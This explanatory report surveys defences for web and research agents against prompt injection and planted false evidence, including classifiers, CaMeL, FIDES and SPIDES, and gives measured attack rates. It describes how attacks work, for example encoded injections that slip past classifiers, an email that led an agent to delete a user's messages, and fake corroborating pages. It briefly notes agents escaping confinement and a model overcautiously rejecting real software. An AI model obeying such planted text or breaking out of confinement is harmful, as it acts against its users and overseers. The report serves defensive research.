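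A classifier can check a page before the main model reads it, which adds a delay, or while the model is deciding what to do, as Chrome does. The second approach can still prevent harmful actions if the software waits for the classifier's result before carrying out any action.

| Response | Example | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block or remove the page | BrowseSafe, Perplexity's classifier, replaces it with a notice | The agent loses the page and may fail the task |
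| Stop the action | Chrome prevents actions based on the flagged content | The agent cannot use the page to act |
| Warn the model | Claude in Chrome tells the model to be suspicious of the content | Little, but protection depends on the model |
| Ask the user | Claude may check with the user before acting on a flagged page | An interruption, which the user may wave through |

BrowseSafe's notice leaves out the attack's text because the details could mislead the agent again as it explains the problem to the user, or help the attacker improve the next attempt. The Claude responses come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

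### BrowseSafe and its benchmark

Perplexity published a benchmark of web pages with *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which argues that earlier benchmarks relied too heavily on single-line attacks in simple text. Real pages contain a lot of harmless material that resembles an attack, such as hidden form fields that hold security tokens and hidden text that helps people who use screen readers.

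The dataset's page structure is based on 100,000 anonymised outputs from a browser agent with millions of users. Each page contains anonymised text from real websites, realistic page code and harmless distractors. About half of the pages also contain an attack. Some attacks are in hidden parts of the page, and a language model worked others into the visible text in the page's own style. The dataset has 11,039 pages for training and 3,680 for testing.

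Zhang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious pages a detector flags and the share of harmless pages it lets through. Balanced accuracy across more than 20 detectors averaged 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three distractors. Detectors were also more accurate on blunt commands (84.9%) than on instructions written to look like ordinary content (74.6%).

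BrowseSafe itself is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, that Perplexity trained on the benchmark's training pages.

| Detector | Malicious pages caught | Balanced accuracy | Typical time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 91.2% | Under 1 second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best setting | 80.1% | 87.3% | 23 to 36 seconds across settings |
| GPT-5, best setting | 79.2% | 86.7% | About 2 seconds |
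| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 22.1% | 61.1% | 0.19 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues say they set BrowseSafe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless pages, but the scores in the table imply a rate closer to 2%. The comparison also favours BrowseSafe because it was the only model trained on these pages. Zhang and colleagues expect that most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training.

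BrowseSafe tests how well its detector handles unfamiliar attacks and websites by retraining it with some of the training data left out. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, did not fall on new websites. It fell from 0.905 to 0.863 on new types of attack, and to 0.788 when attacks appeared in parts of the page that had never contained them in the training data.

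Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest type to detect. Averaged over all the detectors, balanced accuracy was 76.0% on these attacks, compared with 85.0% on the easiest type. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current detectors rely heavily on features of English. Text in other languages can also cause false alarms. In *AgentShield*'s tests, a classifier from the company ProtectAI flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text and 75.0% of harmless Arabic text, which would make an agent nearly useless to many people who work in those languages.

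### An outside test of BrowseSafe

In December 2025 the security company Lasso reported that the classifier BrowseSafe had marked 36% of Lasso's attacks as safe. Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025), in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, describe placing malicious instructions in page code and using an automated tool to disguise them. BrowseSafe did worst when the tool had encoded the text. Underhill (2026) writes in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* that the classifier reads the text in its encoded form, while the agent's model may be able to decode it. Underhill advises developers to decode and standardise pages before classifying them.

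Lasso, which sells competing protection, tested the classifier without an agent behind it and counted every missed attack as a successful hack. A real agent would also have to decode the instruction and obey it, so the 36% figure overstates how often an agent would have done harm.

Dror and colleagues object most strongly to Perplexity's claim that developers could "immediately harden their systems" with BrowseSafe. The research paper makes a more modest claim, that the classifier is one component of a larger system. Neither Lasso's post nor Underhill's article includes a response from Perplexity.

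Perplexity's follow-up, *BrowseSafe++*, does not discuss Lasso's test, but its data suggest that encoded attacks may be rare. Most of its 38,675 attacked pages were built around injections found on real websites, and only 17 used encoding as their main disguise. However, Perplexity found the real injections with a classifier and keyword patterns, and may have missed encoded ones because encoded text tends to evade both.

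The follow-up also introduced two much smaller detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Chen and colleagues trained them on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an attack, so that a detector could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers favoured. When used to protect an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the text detector blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but it was much less effective when an automated attacker could revise the attack text after each failure. Within eight attempts, attacks succeeded on 60.4% of tasks with the detector and 78.9% without it. Within 64 attempts, the rates rose to 84.2% and 93.6%.

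### Anthropic's Chrome extension in 2025

*Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, reports on tests of the company's Chrome extension that measured classifiers together with other safeguards. The tests included 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and the agent worked without asking for approval. In one case, Claude deleted the user's emails after an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons.

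Anthropic rewrote the model's standing instructions, blocked some categories of website and began testing classifiers. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without these safeguards and 11.2% with them, a rate Willison called "still a catastrophic failure rate". On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic reported only the combined effect, so the results do not show how much the classifiers contributed.

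In November, Anthropic published a comparison that separated the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards around it. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
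| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut successful attacks by 42%. Adding the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 cut its rate by a further 5%, while adding the new ones instead cut its rate without safeguards by about 83%. Anthropic had improved both its classifiers and what happened after they flagged an attack, but did not measure the two changes separately. Like OpenAI's scores, these percentages are based on how often individual attacks succeed, not an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once.

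The new safeguards worked less well against attacks that professional testers wrote later. In a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest ones available in November 2025. The test setup had also changed, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, most of the 83% improvement seems to have depended on the attacks Anthropic used to measure it.

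### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, one of which is malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the classifier will catch 0.9 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 112 will be real.

BrowseSafe's alarms were correct 97.8% of the time in Perplexity's test because about half of the test pages were malicious. Attacks are much rarer on the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, the classifier in the example would raise about 1,400 alarms for each correct one. The true attack rate is probably higher, especially in the inbox of someone an attacker has chosen to target.

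Many false alarms come from pages about prompt injection. When Google searched the web for known injection phrasings, most of the matches were harmless, and many were research papers or security articles. Perplexity had a similar experience with its own browser agent. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million different pages flagged by a classifier or keyword patterns, and a panel of three models classified only 5.3% as containing a real injection.

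A low false positive rate per page can still disrupt many tasks. If each harmless page independently has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, an agent that reads 30 such pages has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a research agent that reads 200 has an 87% chance.

Existing detectors vary widely in how often they flag harmless content. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 of them on harmless tool results from simulated agents, such as bank records and calendar entries. Some flagged none of these, while another flagged more than 90%. A detector called PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with very high confidence, and its false alarms would have stopped about 60% of the tasks in one benchmark.

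Liu also adjusted each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark whose material it had trained on, but only 2.1% in a benchmark of realistic agent tasks. A developer choosing a classifier should therefore test it on the pages and tool results that their own agent reads. Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, so even the best detectors would probably catch fewer attacks from someone trying to evade them.

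### Choosing between blocking and warning

In the 10,000-page example, blocking every flagged page loses about 111 harmless pages for each malicious page blocked. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do at least 111 times as much harm as losing a harmless page. If the model would have ignored nine out of ten attacks anyway, a successful attack would have to do about 1,100 times as much harm.

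How much a blocked page disrupts an agent's work depends on the task. An agent comparing dehumidifiers can use another review if one is blocked, but an agent booking a flight can't finish without the airline's payment page. In Chen and colleagues' test, the detector blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

Warning the user about every flagged page would often be worse than blocking, because so many false alarms would cause approval fatigue. Warning the model instead avoids this and keeps the page available, but, as with spotlighting, the model can ignore the warning. The warning may still help, because models often recognise attacks that they go on to obey. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when separately asked to look for attacks.

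A second classifier can reduce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model. This would add little cost, because the second model would check only about 101 of the 10,000 pages. At the prices Chen and colleagues report, their small detector could screen all 10,000 for about $1.80, and a leading model could review the flagged ones for $2 to $18. The second model probably would not clear every false alarm, since both classifiers may well wrongly flag the same security article.

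The software can also let the agent keep reading after an alarm but restrict what it does next. It might allow a search or another product page but require the user's approval before a payment, a message or a visit to an unfamiliar address. Most false alarms would then not interrupt the user, because most pages do not lead directly to such an action. The restriction should last until the agent starts a new session without the flagged text.

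## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Classifiers miss some injected instructions, and a model can ignore warnings about the ones they catch. A stricter design keeps all untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. One model plans using only the user's request, while another reads web pages and emails but has no tools.

### The dual-model proposal

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) calls these the privileged model and the quarantined model. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them and carries out the actions.

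Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. When it requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email may corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools. As an exception, Willison allowed the controller to return an answer to the privileged model if the controller can check it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

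Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model removes the protection. The summary could also trick the user, for example into copying private data to a website.

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found another flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them to find the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the controller will send the document there.

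### How CaMeL carries out a task

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to fix this flaw. It records where every value came from and checks that record before each action. Suppose a user wants the price of one dehumidifier from three shops, emailed to her colleague Priya, and supplies the three web addresses and Priya's email address. CaMeL's planner, the equivalent of the privileged model, would write a short program like this simplified one:

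```
prices = []
for address in [shop_a, shop_b, shop_c]:
    page = open_page(address)
    price = ask_reader("What is the price?", page, type=number)
    prices.append(price)
send_email(to=priya, body=prices)
```

CaMeL then handles the task as follows:

1. **Planning.** The planner writes the whole program in a restricted form of Python before the agent opens any page. It sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools.
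2. **Running the program.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, follows the program and calls the tools. The planner does not see the results.
3. **Reading.** The quarantined reader receives one page and one question, and has to answer with a number.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may see it. Each price carries the label of its shop's page, the list of prices inherits all three labels, and Priya's address carries a label showing that it came from the user.
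5. **Checking.** Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. The policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address came from the user or belongs to a known contact.

Priya's address passes this check. Bob's address came from the meeting notes, so it would fail, and the software would ask the user to approve it.

The planner must write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that ordinary tool descriptions didn't specify the format. The researchers had to add it, which they considered a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

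The design can also improve privacy. Extracting a price is easier than writing a program, so a small reader model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that supplies the planner would then never see the user's documents.

### What a malicious page can still change

Suppose the second shop's page contains an instruction to report a price of £49 and forward the user's mailbox to a stranger. The reader may return the false price, and Priya would then receive it. The reader cannot forward the mailbox, because it has no tools and the program contains no step that opens the mailbox. The page cannot change the recipient, because the program takes Priya's address directly from the user's request. It also cannot affect the other two prices, because the reader sees each page separately.

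*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means the planner alone decides which actions the program can take, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means untrusted text cannot manipulate the values used in those actions and conditions. Separating the planner from the model that reads untrusted text provides only control-flow integrity. CaMeL's policies add protection for particular values, such as an email's recipient, but they do not protect a price the agent reads from a web page, because the user asked for whatever the page says.

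Small changes to the request can weaken the protection considerably. If the user asks for a description of each shop's offer, the reader has to return free text, and a malicious page could put a fraudulent message into an email that Priya trusts. If the user asks the agent to order from the cheapest shop, the false £49 price may determine which shop gets her money. The attacker does not need to add an action, because the program already includes an order.

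CaMeL's protection also rests on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the tool descriptions contain no planted instructions. A user who pastes text from a malicious page into the request shows it to the planner.
- The labels are correct, and the interpreter has no security flaws.
- The policies forbid what the user would want them to forbid.
- The planner understands the request. If it writes a program that buys a dehumidifier when the user wanted a comparison, isolation will not help.

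A shop can also publish a false price without any injection, so someone still has to check the sources.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but plans one step at a time, so it can adapt as it goes. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

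When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. Suppose the email lists public prices from the web, and the user adds a discount code that only she and Priya may see. The email's content is untrusted because the prices came from the web, and only she and Priya may read it.

FIDES hides a result behind a variable name only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. The planner can use the variable without opening it, for example by putting it in an email. If the planner opens it, the whole context takes on the variable's trust and confidentiality labels, which restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

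Software checks those labels against two main policies. One allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can adjust these policies, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body of the message.

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from untrusted text before it can continue. If the user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the planner has to know whether there is a request. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planner the answer. A developer may decide that a one-word answer cannot carry an injected instruction and let the agent act on that answer. An attacker could still cause a false "yes", but could not use it to give the planner new instructions.

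Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can prevent an agent from directly copying secret data somewhere an attacker can see it. The proof does not cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails an accountant only when the user's bank balance is low, anyone who sees the email go out learns something about the balance. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

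### Six design patterns

Developers do not always need a system as elaborate as CaMeL or FIDES. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
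|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content the actions use, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, which software or another model combines with the rest | Falsify the answer about its own document |
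| Dual model | A planner refers to untrusted text by variable names, and a quarantined model reads it | Falsify the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values, unless a policy blocks their use |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text, such as the user's original request, once the model no longer needs it | Influence the model until the software removes it |

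Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply map-reduce to a product recommender, which closely resembles the dehumidifier comparison. One bad review page could then distort its own entry but not the entries for other products. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

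### How many tasks still work

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, running both on GPT-4o, with and without policies. The averages in the table give the four environments equal weight, and the counts of successful attacks exclude wrongly scored cases, which the researchers removed manually.

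| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 84% | 152 |
| Basic agent, with policies | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 50% | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack even on the basic agent, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. Hiding untrusted text recovered some of those tasks because the planner's context stayed trusted for longer. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with policies when GPT-4o was the planner, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, a better planner.

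Some of FIDES's task failures were by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. FIDES blocks the payment because it cannot distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

Other researchers have found a similar loss with CaMeL. In *Kairos* (2026), one agent completed 87.0% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 40.4% with CaMeL's policies, while attack success fell from 28.3% to 0.4%. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in *SecureClaw* (2026) but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. It completed 18 of 48 in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). All three papers present competing systems, and their researchers may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as its developers would, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, CaMeL completed less than half the ordinary tasks in each paper.

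An agent could complete many blocked tasks by asking the user for permission, but frequent requests risk approval fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a version of FIDES that considers the policies while planning, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals.

### The work of writing policies

Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among its main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, said he had enough trouble thinking through security policies himself and was nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

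An agent's policy may need to change with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 7745 on the code-hosting site GitLab. A strict policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context contains untrusted text. The software could clear the context before setting the new permissions, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

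A language model could write these policies, but its mistakes would become security holes. An instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" does not define "sensitive". According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, no current method can prove that a formal rule matches what the user meant.

CaMeL's programs are also hard to check before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this partly to Python, which does not fix in advance what type of value each variable will hold.

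### Why open-ended browsing is harder

In the price example, the planner can write the whole program because the user supplied the three addresses. If she asks for "a good dehumidifier" instead, the agent has to search, choose among the results and use what it finds to decide what to read next. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions would work whatever the data turned out to be. They count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. The share is probably higher for open-ended research than for any of these, so AgentDojo results may overstate how well the designs would work for research.

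A planner can try to prepare for everything it might encounter, but this makes its programs long. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and five tool calls. Their programs for operating a desktop computer averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run.

It is also hard to write policies for clicks. Software can check the labelled recipient field in an email tool, but a click has only a position on the screen, and depending on what is there, it might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write policies at this level. Their system, ceLLMate, instead checks the requests that a browser sends to websites, because a request shows more clearly what a click will do. This requires website developers to explain what each kind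 of request means, and ceLLMate doesn't track whether planted text influenced a request that its policy allows.

A browsing agent usually has to look at a page to use it. A shop's page may contain both the shop's buttons and a stranger's review, so hiding the whole page from the planner would also hide the buttons it needs to click. Chrome lets its planner read pages and isolates only the User Alignment Critic, the model that checks actions.

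### Isolation for agents that use a screen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner has no access to the screen. It writes a program with many branches, and a quarantined vision model checks conditions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, to determine which branch runs.

The new design reportedly keeps up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, when it has five attempts at each of 109 tasks and any success counts. It completed only 28% of the tasks on the first attempt. The 57% figure is relevant only if something can recognise which attempt worked and undo the others, which is difficult if the agent has already sent an email.

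The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

Foerster and colleagues left out policies because clicks contained nothing clear for a policy to check. Without policies, an attacker could influence which branch of the program ran, but still could not add an action to it. The researchers made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Neither comparing the screenshot with the page's code nor consulting a second vision model reliably prevented such attacks.

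### Hiding only part of a web page

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shows the planner the parts of a page that the site's owner vouches for and replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders. The planner can query a quarantined model about a placeholder, but that model can only return a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

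In tests of three models on 100 tasks across ten imitation websites, agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it. The defence raised costs by 5% to 84%. A separate test used strengthened versions of existing attacks, and none succeeded.

This approach relies on site owners to label their pages honestly. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules each for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had a language model infer the labels from a page's structure, and its labels mostly matched people's, but the guarantee requires every label to be correct.

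*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds FIDES-style labels to this approach. The user lists the sites she trusts, and the sites' owners label each part of a page by its integrity and by who may read it. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted. Before the agent clicks or submits a form on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, the software checks whether untrusted text has influenced the action. If it has, the software asks the user.

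Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The table combines their results for tasks that depend on what the agent reads and tasks that don't.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
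| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |

The loss is much smaller than in the AgentDojo tests of CaMeL. Claude Opus 5.5 even did better with SPIDES, because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the planner kept some of Anthropic's safety filters from stopping the task. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

No attack succeeded against SPIDES in a deliberately harsh test, where the software replaced a planner's choice with the attacker's whenever a planted instruction reached the planner. SOPGuard, which tracks only the site that data came from, let through 53% to 73% of attacks. The masking system by Nikolić and colleagues let through 5% to 7%. The attacks that got past the masking system were all among six that falsified information the agent needed to choose its next action, much as a false £49 could determine where an order goes.

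The perfect score also depends on Zverev and colleagues' assumption that the user would recognise every approval request an attacker had influenced. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task on average. Real users approve many harmful requests, so some attacks would probably get through.

SPIDES also cannot always distinguish between people on the same site. If a user lets a social network receive her address, the software may not detect when the agent posts it publicly instead of sending it to a friend.

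### Guarantees compared with trained resistance

Willison prefers guarantees because attackers can keep trying until they find an exception. He argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is a "failing grade" in application security. For example, GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all of OpenAI's automated attacks, but Gray Swan's repeated attempts still succeeded in some scenarios.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can read a policy and explain why it blocked an action. If the software enforces the policy correctly, tightening it cannot allow an action that it already blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because the new model can be weaker than the last one in some respects.

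A common objection is that capable agents will find holes in the software that confines them, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The paper replies that the confinement there was incomplete, because the shared software service left an indirect route to the internet. This is a fair defence of the principle, but the incident also shows how hard the principle is to apply, because one overlooked service was enough to defeat the confinement.

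Training a model to ignore planted instructions requires no labels or policies and leaves the agent free to change its plan. It can also protect the content of an answer, which isolation does not. A model trained this way is less likely to report the false £49, so developers have good reason to use one even as the quarantined reader.

Isolation is most worthwhile when an agent has valuable access and a predictable job, such as copying invoice totals into an accounting system. The developer knows which tools the job needs and can write the policies once. Isolation offers less to a logged-out agent doing open-ended research, because an attacker has little to steal from it and the agent needs to follow unexpected leads. If the user later wants to buy a dehumidifier the agent recommended, she can start a fresh session and give the planner only the product model, shop and price that she has checked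 herself.

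## Checking sources and limiting harmful content in research reports

A research agent has to judge its sources as well as resist instructions embedded in web pages, because a false price can reach the report even if the planner never sees web text. The agent also needs limits on what it will compile about private people and dangerous subjects.

### Why injection defences miss a false page

Suppose a review site states that a £400 dehumidifier came first in a laboratory test that never took place. The page contains no instructions for the instruction hierarchy to rank or for a classifier trained on planted commands to detect. Spotlighting marks the review as outside material, but the agent was looking for outside material. The agent opens a public page and recommends a product, as the user asked, so there is no reason for an address check or an approval prompt to stop it.

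Some sellers plant reviews like this one. Others write pages so that AI search tools will find and repeat them, a practice researchers call generative engine optimisation. Much of this is ordinary marketing, but the same techniques can promote a false claim. Once other sites copy the claim, an agent that counts how many pages support it may mistake the copies for a consensus.

### How often agents accept false evidence

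Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared planted instructions with planted evidence. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each one chose a product or service for the attacker to promote. Their software replaced one or three of the top search results with planted pages. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's choice.

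| What the attacker planted | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| A false claim hidden in a page | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the search summary only | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

Most of these models could ignore a hidden command but not a convincing set of fake sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of all attacks and in 73% of those where three pages appeared to agree. The test assumed that the attacker's pages were already in the search results, so these rates do not show how often an ordinary search would lead a model to recommend the attacker's choice.

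Longer research tasks are vulnerable too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. They tested two open-source research systems, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research. No report reached the false conclusion without a false document, but an average of 54.7% endorsed it with one. Reports that only mentioned or rejected the conclusion did not count as endorsing it.

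The models could recognise these documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access had all rejected, including the three models that ran the open-source systems. Yet when writing reports, the same models relied on the false document in 40.5% of cases when it was there from the start and 44.2% when it appeared during the research. The rate rose sharply when it appeared just before the agent wrote the report, perhaps because the agent had little chance to check it.

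The two studies disagree about whether more false sources do more damage. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with each added source that looked distinct, but not when the same source was repeated. Zhu and colleagues found no consistent increase after the first document. Their standard document already looked like a research paper from a prestigious institution, so it may have needed less support from other documents. In both studies, a planted page's position in the search results made little difference.

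Agents also do not always search further when a source is wrong. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one plausible but false article at the top of the search results caused accuracy to collapse in six leading models. The models did little extra searching, even though they had unlimited access to truthful pages.

True evidence can also mislead an agent that applies it to the wrong question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions slightly and planted accurate documents that answered the altered versions. Accuracy on the original questions fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. In the dehumidifier task, an agent could make the same mistake with an accurate test of last year's model.

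An agent can also be too suspicious. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real open-source agent framework, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted invented add-ons for agents in 17 of 18 cases. A developer who measures only attack success would not notice that an agent rejects real software.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, dots, with notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. But this result may not carry over to web research, where an agent can face a page of misleading search results that all seem to agree.

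### Checking one claim step by step

Suppose a draft report states that a dehumidifier "removes 20 litres of water a day in a typical home". The agent has found the figure on the manufacturer's site, a shop's site, two blogs and an unfamiliar review site. It has also found a consumer magazine's test with a lower figure. The agent, or software that checks its work, could handle the claim as follows:

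1. Rank the sites. The developer can put manufacturers and established testing organisations above unknown sites, or exclude unknown sites altogether for medical questions. The unfamiliar review site goes to the bottom.
2. Open the primary page. The shop and both blogs credit the manufacturer, whose specification gives 20 litres a day at 30°C and 80% humidity. The other pages had left out those conditions.
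3. Count independent origins. The manufacturer, the shop and the blogs provide one origin between them. The magazine ran its own test, so it provides a second. The review site does not explain where its figure came from, so it adds nothing.
4. Record the date and author. The magazine names its tester and tested the current version in March 2026. One blog describes a version from 2022, so its figure would be irrelevant even if the blogger had measured it.
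5. Show the disagreement. The magazine collected 9 litres a day at 20°C and 60% humidity. Both figures can be correct, so the report should give both, with their conditions.
6. Check that the cited passage supports the sentence. The manufacturer's page supports "20 litres" but not "in a typical home".

The corrected sentence would say that the manufacturer rates the machine at 20 litres a day in hot, humid air, but a magazine collected 9 litres in a cooler, drier room. For the final check, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses three labels: supported, insufficient and contradictory. The original sentence counts as insufficient. Separating the last two is useful because an insufficient claim may only need a better source or narrower wording, while a contradicted one has to change.

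Software should rank a site by its actual domain, not by how official the page looks. In Chen and colleagues' test, the attacker could imitate an institution but had no control over real government or university domains. Ranking also has drawbacks. The owner of a broken dehumidifier may report a fault on a forum months before any testing organisation does. A primary source is also not always neutral, since the manufacturer wants to sell the machine.

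Copied wording and links back to the same press release are good clues that pages share an origin, but an attacker can write three differently worded pages with no visible connection. When an agent cannot tell where a page got its information, it should not count the page as independent confirmation.

Telling a model to check its sources helps only partly. Zhu and colleagues prompted agents to treat what they found as unverified until they had corroborated it, and to qualify or omit weak claims. They also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Both measures made agents less likely to adopt false conclusions, but even together they did not eliminate the problem. The second agent searched the same sources, so it could find the same false document.

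### What audits of citations have found

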